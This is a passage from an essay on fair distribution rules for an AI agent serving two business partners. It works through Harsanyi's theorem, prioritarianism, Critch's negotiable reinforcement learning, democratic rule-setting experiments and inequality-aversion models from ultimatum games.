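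In the office, D3 could be an equal share of the legal contract, which would give each partner 21 if well-being could be moved from Ann to Bo one for one. Suppose Ann refuses to do the legal work unless she ends up with at least 24. The best option for Bo is then (24, 18), and maximin favours it because he would get only 17 under Level. The agent can truthfully tell Bo that no available option is better for him, but this is true only because of Ann's demand, which leaves her with 3 points more than the equal share would and him with 3 fewer.

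There may also be a real barrier to sharing, since Ann can't pass on everything she gains from the contract. If Bo gains half a point for every point she gives up, an equal split leaves them both at 18, which still beats Level. If he gains only a third of a point, an equal split leaves them both at 16.5, which is worse than Level. To take Cohen's question seriously, an agent would have to find out how much of the gap comes from the work and how much from the terms Ann sets for doing it.

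Cohen accepted paying people more for unusually hard or unpleasant work, because he wanted to count the burden of a job as well as the income. The partners' scores already reflect this burden, since they include free time and how interesting the work is. If Ann's legal work were exhausting, equal well-being would require paying her more than Bo.

Barry had anticipated an objection like this, and argued that freedom to choose one's occupation is a basic liberty, so a just society can't force talented people to work on equal terms. This is a good reason for the agent not to trick or pressure Ann into taking the contract, but it doesn't show that her demand is fair. Fisher and McClennen argue that if D3 is feasible, another option, D4, would be better for the talented and no worse for anyone else, so it would be irrational to stop at D3. But in the office, splitting the contract equally uses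 up all 42 points, so nothing is left over for Ann unless she does more work. If she would do more only for a larger share, Cohen could ask the same question again.

It seems best for the agent to take Ann's refusal into account when predicting what will happen, but not to treat it as a justification for the unequal split. If she really won't change her mind, (24, 18) is better for Bo than Level, and turning it down would only hurt him. But if an agent always treats people's demands as limits on the available options, they have a reason to make more demands. The agent could at least propose (21, 21) first, and tell Bo which limits come from the client and which come from Ann.

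### Harsanyi's theorem

All of these rules assume that the agent knows what each option will lead to, but in practice it usually has to choose between gambles. In 1955 Harsanyi showed that risk creates a serious problem for any rule other than adding up utilities. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) think that few, if any, results of the past century have done more for ethical theory than Harsanyi's.

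It rests on three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so we can give every outcome a number and rank gambles by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability.
2. The moral ranking of gambles also follows expected utility theory.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

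The last assumption is the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies the idea of a Pareto improvement to people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts all three assumptions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

A coin toss gives the idea of the proof. Let V be the moral value of an outcome, with V(0, 0) set at zero. In one gamble, heads gives Ann a good outcome, a, and Bo a good outcome, b, while tails gives them both nothing. In another, heads gives Ann a and Bo nothing, and tails gives Bo b and Ann nothing. Ann has an even chance of a in both gambles, and Bo has an even chance of b. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the ex ante Pareto principle they are equally good morally. Since the moral value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, this means:

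V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

The value of an outcome therefore splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bo. The second step uses gambles in which only Ann's outcome varies. The moral ranking of these gambles must match hers, so her part must be her utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true for Bo, so V must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

Maximin fails the first step because it gives (30, 30) a value of 30 but gives both (30, 0) and (0, 30) a value of 0. Subtracting points for inequality also fails the first step. A sum of square roots passes the first step but fails the second if people rank gambles by their expected well-being.

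The theorem doesn't show that everyone should have equal weight, which requires a separate assumption of impartiality. But it seems fairly robust otherwise. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, found that weighted sums also result when people can't always say which of two gambles they prefer, provided that the group respects this hesitant kind of agreement.

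The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. It argues that the theorem's assumptions are so elementary that we should trust them more than the intuition that an AI's goals need "a term for equality or something". This is too hasty, because the assumptions seem much less obvious when we apply them to particular gambles.

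### A gamble that both partners want

Suppose Ann and Bo have a different choice. A client will take on only one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The winner will end up with a well-being of 30 and the other partner with 0. Alternatively, the agent can find them ordinary work that is certain to leave each at 14.

| | Toss | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's expected well-being | 15 | 14 |
| Bo's expected well-being | 15 | 14 |
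| Total in the end | 30 | 28 |
| Sum of square roots in the end | 5.48 | 7.48 |

Both partners expect 15 from the toss and prefer it, as does an agent that adds up well-being. But an agent that adds up the square roots of their final well-being prefers the sure option by a wide margin, and would still prefer that option if it gave them only 8 each. The agent would then give up nearly half of what each partner expects from the toss, against the wishes of both.

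"Everyone gains" is ambiguous here too. Ann and Bo both start at 10, and the toss raises each person's expected well-being above that, so it is a Pareto improvement in expected well-being. But whoever loses the toss will lose 10 points, so it isn't a Pareto improvement in their final well-being.

A prioritarian agent could avoid the disagreement by applying the square root to each person's expected well-being instead. The toss would then score 7.75 and the sure option 7.48, so the agent would choose the toss. But it would prefer (14, 14) to either result of the toss, (30, 0) if the coin lands heads or (0, 30) if it lands tails. Any agent that thinks it an improvement to move a point of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one will sometimes have to go against everyone's expected interests or choose what it knows to be the worse result.

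The problem depends on how people feel about risk. The table assumes that a gamble is as good for Ann as her average well-being under it, but many people are more cautious than that with their lives. If Ann and Bo each ranked gambles by the expected square root of their well-being, the toss would be worth 2.74 to each of them and the sure option 3.74, so both would turn the toss down. The sum of their utilities would then be a sum of square roots, and Harsanyi's theorem would support a version of the priority view. But this would be a coincidence, because there is no obvious reason why Ann's caution about her own future should match the moral weight due to people who are badly off.

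### Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's second assumption, that the moral ranking follows expected utility theory, has also been disputed. If the client lets the agent decide which partner gets the contract, the agent could give it to Ann or toss a coin. If (30, 0) and (0, 30) are equally good, expected utility theory implies that a toss between them is exactly as good as either, and that the agent has no reason to toss the coin.

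The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives Bo a fair chance. He concluded that a theory suited to one person's choices doesn't carry over to choices for a group. *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) lists this concern among the serious drawbacks of Harsanyi's result.

Harsanyi's defenders can say that the coin only guards against favouritism, so giving Ann the contract outright would be just as good if everyone knew that the agent was impartial. They could also accept that the chance matters and include it in the description of the outcomes, so that getting nothing after an even chance of 30 differs from getting nothing because the agent never considered you. The agent can then prefer the toss without violating expected utility theory, but it can no longer judge outcomes by the well-being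 scores alone. For an AI agent, the worry about favouritism may be enough reason to toss the coin, since Bo can watch the toss but can't easily check why the agent chose Ann.

### Should the agent follow a unanimous preference for risk?

Diamond's point favours a toss over giving Ann the contract, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should prefer a toss to the sure 14. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that an agent that cares about the worse-off should choose the sure option, even though the toss is better in expectation for everyone.

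They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine will leave both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The other will leave one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so someone looking after either child alone would choose it.

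Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would rightly prefer to give both of them 0.8. She doesn't know which child it will be, but she knows that one of them will do badly and that she would prefer 0.8 for both in either case. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and they think a basic requirement of rationality is that she choose it now. The children's guardians prefer the risky medicine only because they don't know whose child will lose. If they knew, one of them would object to it.

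By the same reasoning, a prioritarian agent should choose (14, 14) over the toss. This reasoning doesn't apply when only one person's interests are at stake. If the agent were choosing for Ann alone between a sure 14 and an even chance of 30 or 0, it would prefer the gamble if it knew she would win and the sure 14 if it knew she would lose. It couldn't tell in advance which it would choose with full information, so it could reasonably go by her expected well-being.

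A utilitarian can reject the argument at the start, because it assumes that (0.8, 0.8) is better than (1, 0.65). In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey calls indifference to how utility is distributed the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism. For people who share that reaction, the argument is powerful. It shows that they can't add the ex ante Pareto principle to their view just because it sounds harmless.

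But Teresa is a stranger giving away her own medicine, and an AI agent is usually in a different position. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that if two people have asked someone to serve their expected interests, that person may have good reason to do what both prefer. Ann and Bo's agent is in roughly this position. If they understand that one of them will end up with nothing and still want the toss, the agent would be presumptuous to refuse.

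A public body has less reason to defer. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the Task Force also had a duty to women whose undiagnosed cancers would make them among the worst off. If a government used an AI system to allocate medical care, the system would have a similar duty.

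The conflict is also less common than the example suggests, because it requires high stakes. Suppose the agent makes a thousand separate choices, each a thousandth the size of the original. If it takes the toss every time, there is about a 97 percent chance that both partners end up with more than 14. The square-root rule also favours the toss for choices this small. An agent that makes many minor decisions can therefore usually do what is best for everyone in expectation, and be cautious only with the few gambles that could ruin someone.

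### When stakeholders disagree about what will happen

Ann and Bo agreed that the coin was fair, but stakeholders often disagree about probabilities. When they do, even a weighted sum with fixed weights can leave everyone worse off in their own judgment. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proved this for two people who jointly own a machine. Critch later developed the result with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell, and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents another version.

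Critch asks which policies the owners could accept in advance without passing up another that both would prefer. He assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Under any such policy, the machine has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. As events unfold, it also has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened.

Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance that parliament will pass a certain bill by June, and Bo thinks there is a 10 percent chance. They start as equal partners, each with a weight of 0.5. If the bill passes, their weights become:

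- Ann: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Bo: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The agent now gives Ann's well-being nine times as much weight as Bo's. If the bill fails, the weights reverse.

To see why they would both agree to this, suppose that the bill has no effect on their work and the agent can wait until June to reorganise the business. If the bill passes, the weights are nine to one in Ann's favour and the agent chooses Steep. If it fails, they are nine to one in Bo's favour and the agent chooses Level. Ann thinks the bill has a 90% chance of passing, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 17, or 28.7. Bo thinks it has a 10% chance, so he expects 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 17, or 16.5. Both prefer this to Middle, which would give them 24 and 16. In effect they have bet on the bill, and the agent settles the bet by changing how much weight it gives each of them.

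The effect builds up. If Ann makes a second prediction of the same kind and is right again, her weight becomes 81 times Bo's. Over many years, the agent would come to work almost entirely for the better forecaster, and the other partner would have agreed to this at the start. That is troubling if Bo forecasts badly because he has had less education or access to information, since he would lose his share of the agent's attention for much the same reasons that he was already behind.

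It is also doubtful whether this sort of agreement deserves respect. If the real probability that the bill passes is p, the bet gives Ann an average of 17 + 13p and Bo an average of 17 − 5p. It is better than Middle for Ann only if p is above about 54 percent, and for Bo only if p is below 20 percent. No single probability makes it better for both, so they agree on the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the bill's chances.

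Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that agreement without shared reasons has no normative standing. If he is right, Critch's result is better read as a warning about what the ex ante Pareto principle requires when people's beliefs differ than as a recommendation. One could reply that adults are entitled to make bets, even foolish ones, but people usually know when they are betting. Bo may not realise that by signing up to a shared agent he has staked his future influence on his view of parliament.

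The agent could reduce the problem by sharing what it knows before it decides anything. If Ann has read the bill and Bo hasn't, he should probably move towards her estimate, and if they come to agree on the probability, their weights will never change. Critch lists this kind of exchange as an unsolved problem, along with people's incentives to misreport their beliefs. His theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Ann alone satisfies it, because nobody could change that policy without making her worse off, but Bo would be unlikely to accept it.

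## The view that the group should settle the rule itself

Some philosophers and AI researchers make agreement the main test of a rule, so they would reject any policy that Bo couldn't accept. They think the agent should follow a standard that the people it serves have settled on or could all accept, rather than choose for itself between adding up scores, the Nash rule and maximin.

Ann and Bo might vote on each decision or agree on a rule before any options come up. They might also leave the agent to work out what they would have agreed to, which gives it much more discretion.

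### Why not add up what people want?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, argues against an AI that maximises people's combined preferences, partly because the answers people give often measure the wrong thing. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Those answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but adding them up to decide whether the model ought to write such stories ignores the people who own the copyright. Similarly, if most of the people who rate a model's answers for harm don't recognise an antisemitic trope, the majority will approve it.

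Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that comparing one person's preferences with another's requires a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They add that working out how to satisfy all of humanity's preferences is computationally intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to build a machine that impartially tries. These last two problems matter little in an office of two people, where the agent can easily add up the scores. But someone still has to decide that a point for Ann counts the same as a point for Bo, and Bo may reasonably ask who made that decision.

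On this view, AI systems should instead follow standards that people negotiate for each role, much as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. People who disagree about what makes a life good can often agree on such standards, because they only have to settle some general requirements and each of them gains from the arrangement.

It is harder to say what makes an agreement fair. On one account, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding account, on which people must also be able to justify the standard to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

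The office example shows why mutual gain may not be enough. Suppose either partner could leave and hire a separate agent, which would take Ann to 22 and Bo to 14. Bo would then turn down Steep, and Ann would turn down Level. Only Middle is better for both than leaving, so they could settle on it without agreeing on what fairness is. But if Bo had nowhere else to go and would fall back to 10, Ann could hold out for Steep. Bo would then end up 4 points worse off only because his bargaining power had changed.

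The partners might also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is often not a serious problem, because people can run separate systems instead. In the example, each partner would then get 2 points fewer than with Middle. Disagreement is more dangerous when the systems do serious harm to other people.

### Claims and wishes

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, object to two popular accounts of alignment: that an AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither account is much use to Ann and Bo's agent. The partners have different intentions, and the agent could help both of them and tell the truth whichever of the three options it chose. Gabriel and Keeling also think these accounts leave out the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects, who may have very different ideas about what is valuable. They propose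 that AI systems follow principles produced by fair processes.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 study, considers principles that would set out the proper "scope and character of each party's claims". A claim is something a person is owed, not just something they want. Bo has a claim to his promised turn for the training course, but his wish for Ann to earn less gives him no claim.

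*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Ann and Bo split the agent's costs equally, so they presumably have equal claims on it. But they could both accept the theory and still disagree about which option it favours, because their claims could be to the gains or to the agent's effort. Equal gains would mean Level, while equal shares of the agent's effort could produce very unequal results.

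### What AI companies have published

AI companies have published principles for handling conflicts between the people their models serve. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes guidance on how its model Claude should balance helpfulness across "principals", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, use a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then developers', then users'.

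This ranking doesn't help if Ann and Bo are both users. If Ann set the agent up and Bo only sends it messages, she might count as the developer, and her instructions would then take priority over his even though they share the costs. But OpenAI lets developers and users override most of the guidelines, so the partners could write their own rule.

The companies' documents don't come from the kind of negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from many other people and several Claude models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules lets people identify and question unfair treatment. That is valuable, but it gives people less influence than a say in setting the rules would.

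In 2023 Anthropic tried a more public process, in which participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The company produced 75 principles from the results. Participants agreed on most statements, although the software also identified two opinion groups. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "most fair and impartial". Ann and Bo could both vote for that principle and still disagree about whether it means Middle or Level. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that vague written principles fail in new situations and need constant patching.

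### Choosing without knowing your place

Perhaps the partners should choose a rule before they know whom it will favour. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. He predicted that people would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the idea to AI and suggests that people behind the veil would lean towards principles that favour equality or the worst-off.

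Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed comprehension questions. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group with three computer bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Only one of the two sets of participants knew their own field when they chose.

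| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, with the veil compared with without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

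If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil did so. The first study's figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. For some people, their original choice would now work against them. Among these people in study 2, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck with that principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had chosen it knowing their field. The corresponding figures for people who had chosen the largest harvest were 29 and 33 percent. Weidinger and colleagues think that preferences this stable deserve more authority. But the extra round was hypothetical, so sticking with a principle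 didn't cost anyone money.

Participants also explained their choices. By one statistical measure, whether people behind the veil in study 1 mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in their choices, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. This suggests that people weren't just insuring themselves against a bad field. However, they gave their explanations after seeing the results, and some may have been justifying what they had already done. Oddly, people in study 4 were still keen to help disadvantaged bots.

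In study 5, participants saw the same charts of who would get what but without the verbal descriptions, and the veil made no significant difference. That should worry anyone who wants an AI to run such a process. An agent that asks Ann and Bo to choose a rule has to describe the rules, and calling one "help for the most disadvantaged" could influence their choice.

Participants could choose between only two principles, which is like offering the partners Steep and Level but not Middle. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for hybrid rules, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. For Ann and Bo, a minimum of 12 would lead to Steep, 15 to Middle and 17 to Level. So they could agree on the hybrid rule and still have the same disagreement over where to set the minimum. All the participants lived in the UK, and people elsewhere might choose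 differently.

### An AI that designs a scheme to win votes

Groups can also vote on a rule after trying it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. Across their first three experiments, 4,776 people from the UK and the US played an investment game in groups of four.

In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins, depending on the group. Players then decided how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a scheme divided it among them.

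The researchers compared the AI's scheme with three others. A strict egalitarian scheme divides the fund equally. A libertarian one gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian one divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

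| Scheme | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In this example, only the libertarian scheme leaves the richer player better off than if they had kept all 10 coins. In the real games, richer players contributed less under the liberal egalitarian scheme when the others had fewer coins, which left less to share.

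To find something more popular, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then optimized the AI's scheme to win as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. Finally, new human players tried the AI's scheme and one rival for ten rounds each, and voted on which to play again. The AI's scheme won 66.2 percent of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8 percent of 740 against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian one. But when the starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian scheme.

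The AI's scheme also rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Koster and colleagues then trained 61 former players as referees to divide the money and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4 percent preferred the AI's scheme to a human referee's.

So an AI can help a group find a rule that its members like better than the familiar ones. But a popular rule isn't necessarily fair, and in the closest contest 45.5 percent of votes went to the rival. Players learned about the schemes by playing, not by hearing reasons for them, so their votes don't show that they would accept the principle behind the winner. Koster and colleagues present their method as a research tool and say it doesn't support government by AI.

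### Negotiation between simulated stakeholders

People could negotiate the terms of a scheme instead of voting on a finished one. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 paper, simulates negotiations over three settings for an AI system: a limit on the disparity between groups, the weight to give to harms, and a budget for accuracy. It compares four ways of negotiating, including the one it proposes, which uses a median step to narrow the range of settings and then applies the Nash rule.

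In 150 rounds, 20 simulated stakeholders always reached an agreement under this protocol, but never did when unanimity was required. Their total satisfaction was 4.06, compared with 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

People usually gain little by exaggerating when the group uses the median of their proposals. If seven people each propose a limit and Bo's is below the middle one, he can't lower the median by proposing an even lower limit. The median wouldn't protect two partners from exaggeration, because the median of two numbers is their average, which Bo could lower as far as he liked.

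Simulations like this can show whether a protocol reaches a decision and how it performs under given assumptions, but not whether people would accept the outcome, because the programmers decide what the simulated stakeholders want and when they give way. The comparison with Nash bargaining isn't neutral, since it measures success by adding up satisfaction, while the Nash rule maximizes a product. It also counts satisfaction only during the negotiation, which may differ from how the system later affects the people it judges.

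### Voting on how to vote

If Ann votes for adding up scores and Bo votes for maximin, they need another way to decide. A larger group can avoid ties, but the way it counts votes may determine the result. Imagine that the firm has nine members, who rank the rules as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Total | Nash rule | Maximin |
| 3 | Maximin | Nash rule | Total |
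| 2 | Nash rule | Maximin | Total |

If the rule with the most first choices wins, the firm adopts the total. If the top two go to a run-off, the Nash rule drops out and its supporters switch to maximin, which wins by 5 to 4. If the members compare the rules in pairs, the Nash rule beats the total by 5 to 4 and maximin by 6 to 3. The members have to choose a voting method before they can vote on a rule, and anyone who can foresee the results will favour the method that suits them.

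In practice, groups often escape this regress because they already have a procedure, such as a partnership agreement that everyone signed before they knew whom it would favour. Defenders can also reply that the other views face the same problem. Somebody has to decide that an agent should maximise the total, and a developer who builds that in has made the decision alone. This is a good reply, but it shows only that some procedure is unavoidable, not which one is fair.

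Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could often follow the norms people would agree to, without making them negotiate. But to work out what Ann and Bo would accept, the agent needs a theory of agreement. If it assumes they would bargain from the status quo as Nash described, it will choose Middle. It could instead imagine them behind a veil of ignorance. Then it will choose Level if it thinks they would be extremely cautious, or Steep if it thinks they would care only about their average prospects. In effect, the agent is still choosing a theory of distribution that the partners haven't agreed to.

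Actual consent is also much easier to get from two partners than from the public. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions, and argue that none of them gives an AI enough justification or political legitimacy to take sides where people reasonably disagree about morality.

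### When a majority takes the larger gain

Suppose Ann and Bo take on a third partner, Dee, and all three start with 10 points. One plan would take Ann and Bo to 20 and Dee to 11. Another would take everyone to 17. The totals are the same, but Ann and Bo can outvote Dee and choose the first plan. A rule that everyone must gain doesn't protect her, because she gains one point. If Ann and Bo vote together every time, she will keep falling further behind.

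Koster and colleagues found a case where this kind of favouritism failed. They trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own income. When the starting amounts were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes, and neglect the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Of 736 participants, 57.2 percent preferred the original AI's scheme. But the richer player could punish the others this way only because they needed the money, and Dee may have nothing that Ann and Bo would miss.

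In the game, a scheme's chance of returning for the final rounds was equal to its share of the votes. If the partners used the same method, Dee's preferred plan would have a one in three chance, so she could expect 13 points instead of 11. This method also gives people no reason to vote strategically, but it will sometimes impose a plan that most people voted against.

A veto would protect Dee more reliably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto in their example, because respect for people means taking their claims seriously even when a majority would rather not. But the group then has to decide which objections deserve a veto, and if it decides by majority vote, the majority could outvote Dee again. Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective, much as laws do.

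Gabriel went further in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argued that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms of justice must meet a standard of public justification, promote fair outcomes, and give particular attention to the worst-off. On that approach, a group can choose its own rule only within limits it didn't choose. This seems right, but the agent, or whoever designs it, still needs a view about which distributions are unacceptable.

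### People who had no say

Ann and Bo could agree on everything and still treat other people badly. If the firm takes the legal contract, Bo's regular customers may have to find another translator, and nobody has asked them. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, recommend that operators of an AI system state its purpose and get informed approval from stakeholders before it affects them. People it affects indirectly could file complaints about a system they never approved.

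A literal requirement of approval would give too many people a veto. Rival translators would also lose work if the firm won the contract, so they would have reason to refuse. The agent therefore has to distinguish effects that give people a claim, such as breaking a promise to a customer, from the ordinary results of competition. Someone has to make that distinction before the process starts, because it determines who takes part.

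For systems that affect a whole country, a random sample can represent people who would never come forward. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* describes how Taiwan dealt with fraudulent online advertisements. Organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 people who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation discussed the problem in groups of ten. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament. The article credits this process with eliminating the advertisements by 2025, but it was written by someone who took part and doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the laws.

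Fraud is also easier to agree on than distribution, because almost nobody defends it. And a national sample leaves out foreigners and future generations, who may have a lot at stake. The participants can speak on their behalf, but may be tempted to vote themselves the larger gain, as Ann and Bo were with Dee.

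## Why people turn down unequal gains: the experiments

If Bo votes against Steep, we can't tell from his vote whether he envies Ann, thinks someone has treated him unfairly, or dislikes large gaps no matter who is ahead. An agent that followed Harsanyi would disregard the envy but look into the complaint about unfairness. An egalitarian would take the dislike of gaps seriously as a moral judgement. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have watched people refuse gains much like Bo's, and some of their experiments help separate these motives.

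### The ultimatum game

In 1982, the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues published experiments with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share; otherwise, neither gets anything. Any offer above zero is therefore a Pareto improvement in goods. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

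People rarely play this way. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, combined 875 offers from earlier experiments in several countries. Of these, 71 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and only 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. Low offers are risky because about half of responders in industrialised societies refuse very unequal splits, such as those that give them 20 percent or less, according to *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers*.

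Envy, a sense of unfair treatment and a dislike of inequality could each explain why people turn down unequal gains. To tell these motives apart, researchers need situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | Envy | Sense of unfair treatment | Dislike of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposer offers the responder 20 percent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A random draw gives the responder 20 percent | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
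| A proposer offers the responder 80 percent | Accept | Accept | May refuse |
| Someone divides goods between two strangers | No preference | Depends on what each stranger has done | Equal shares, even if something goes to waste |

### A model of being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If Ann has x_A and Bo has x_B, Bo's utility is:

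U_B = x_B − α(x_A − x_B) when he is behind

U_B = x_B − β(x_B − x_A) when he is ahead

Alpha (α) is how much each point of the gap bothers a person when he is behind, and beta (β) is how much it bothers him when he is ahead. Separating the two avoids a fault in Russell's formula, which counts envy as a benefit once the envious person is ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that beta, which measures how much a person minds each dollar of their lead, is at least 0 but below 1. If Bo is ahead of Ann and his beta is 0.5, he doesn't care whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to her, because giving it away costs him a dollar but narrows the gap by two. If his beta were 1, he would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce his lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

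The formula also gives the smallest share that a responder will accept. If the responder gets a share s, the proposer gets 1 − s and the gap is 1 − 2s. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of zero, so the responder accepts a share below one half only if:

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2α) ≥ α

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

When alpha is 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. The share rises with alpha but never reaches 50 percent. Ann and Bo start with equal amounts, so the same rule applies to their gains. Steep gives Bo 2 of the 22 points they gain, or 9 percent, while Middle gives him 6 of 20, or 30 percent. With an alpha of 0.5, he would refuse Steep and accept Middle.

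To match the results of ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an alpha of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1, and 10 percent have 4. This can explain why even selfish proposers make decent offers. Suppose there are 36 coins to divide. If the proposer offers 9, only 60 percent of responders will accept, so he can expect 27 × 0.6, or 16.2 coins. If he offers 12, 90 percent will accept and he can expect 21.6. If he offers 16, everyone will accept, but he keeps only 20. A selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third of the coins, and an agent would be mistaken to take that offer as a sign of generosity.

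An agent could also underestimate how much people dislike being behind. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder. In each country, the responder ended up with all the gains after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this even if all the proposers hate being behind, because a proposer who holds out for a fairer split loses the deal to somebody else and the gap remains. When responders compete with each other instead, most soon become willing to accept nothing. So if Bo accepts poor terms in a crowded market, that may only show that he can't get better ones.

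The formula doesn't fit every game. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse the offer, and the model predicts that the first player will give away either nothing or half. In one experiment, about 60 percent of people gave something in between. The model can fit this result if the discomfort of being ahead grows faster than the gap.

### How large are alpha and beta?

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of alpha and beta from 40 articles. Giving more weight to precise estimates, they estimated an average alpha of 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average beta of 0.331 (95 percent interval 0.266 to 0.396). At the average alpha, the smallest acceptable share is about 24 percent.

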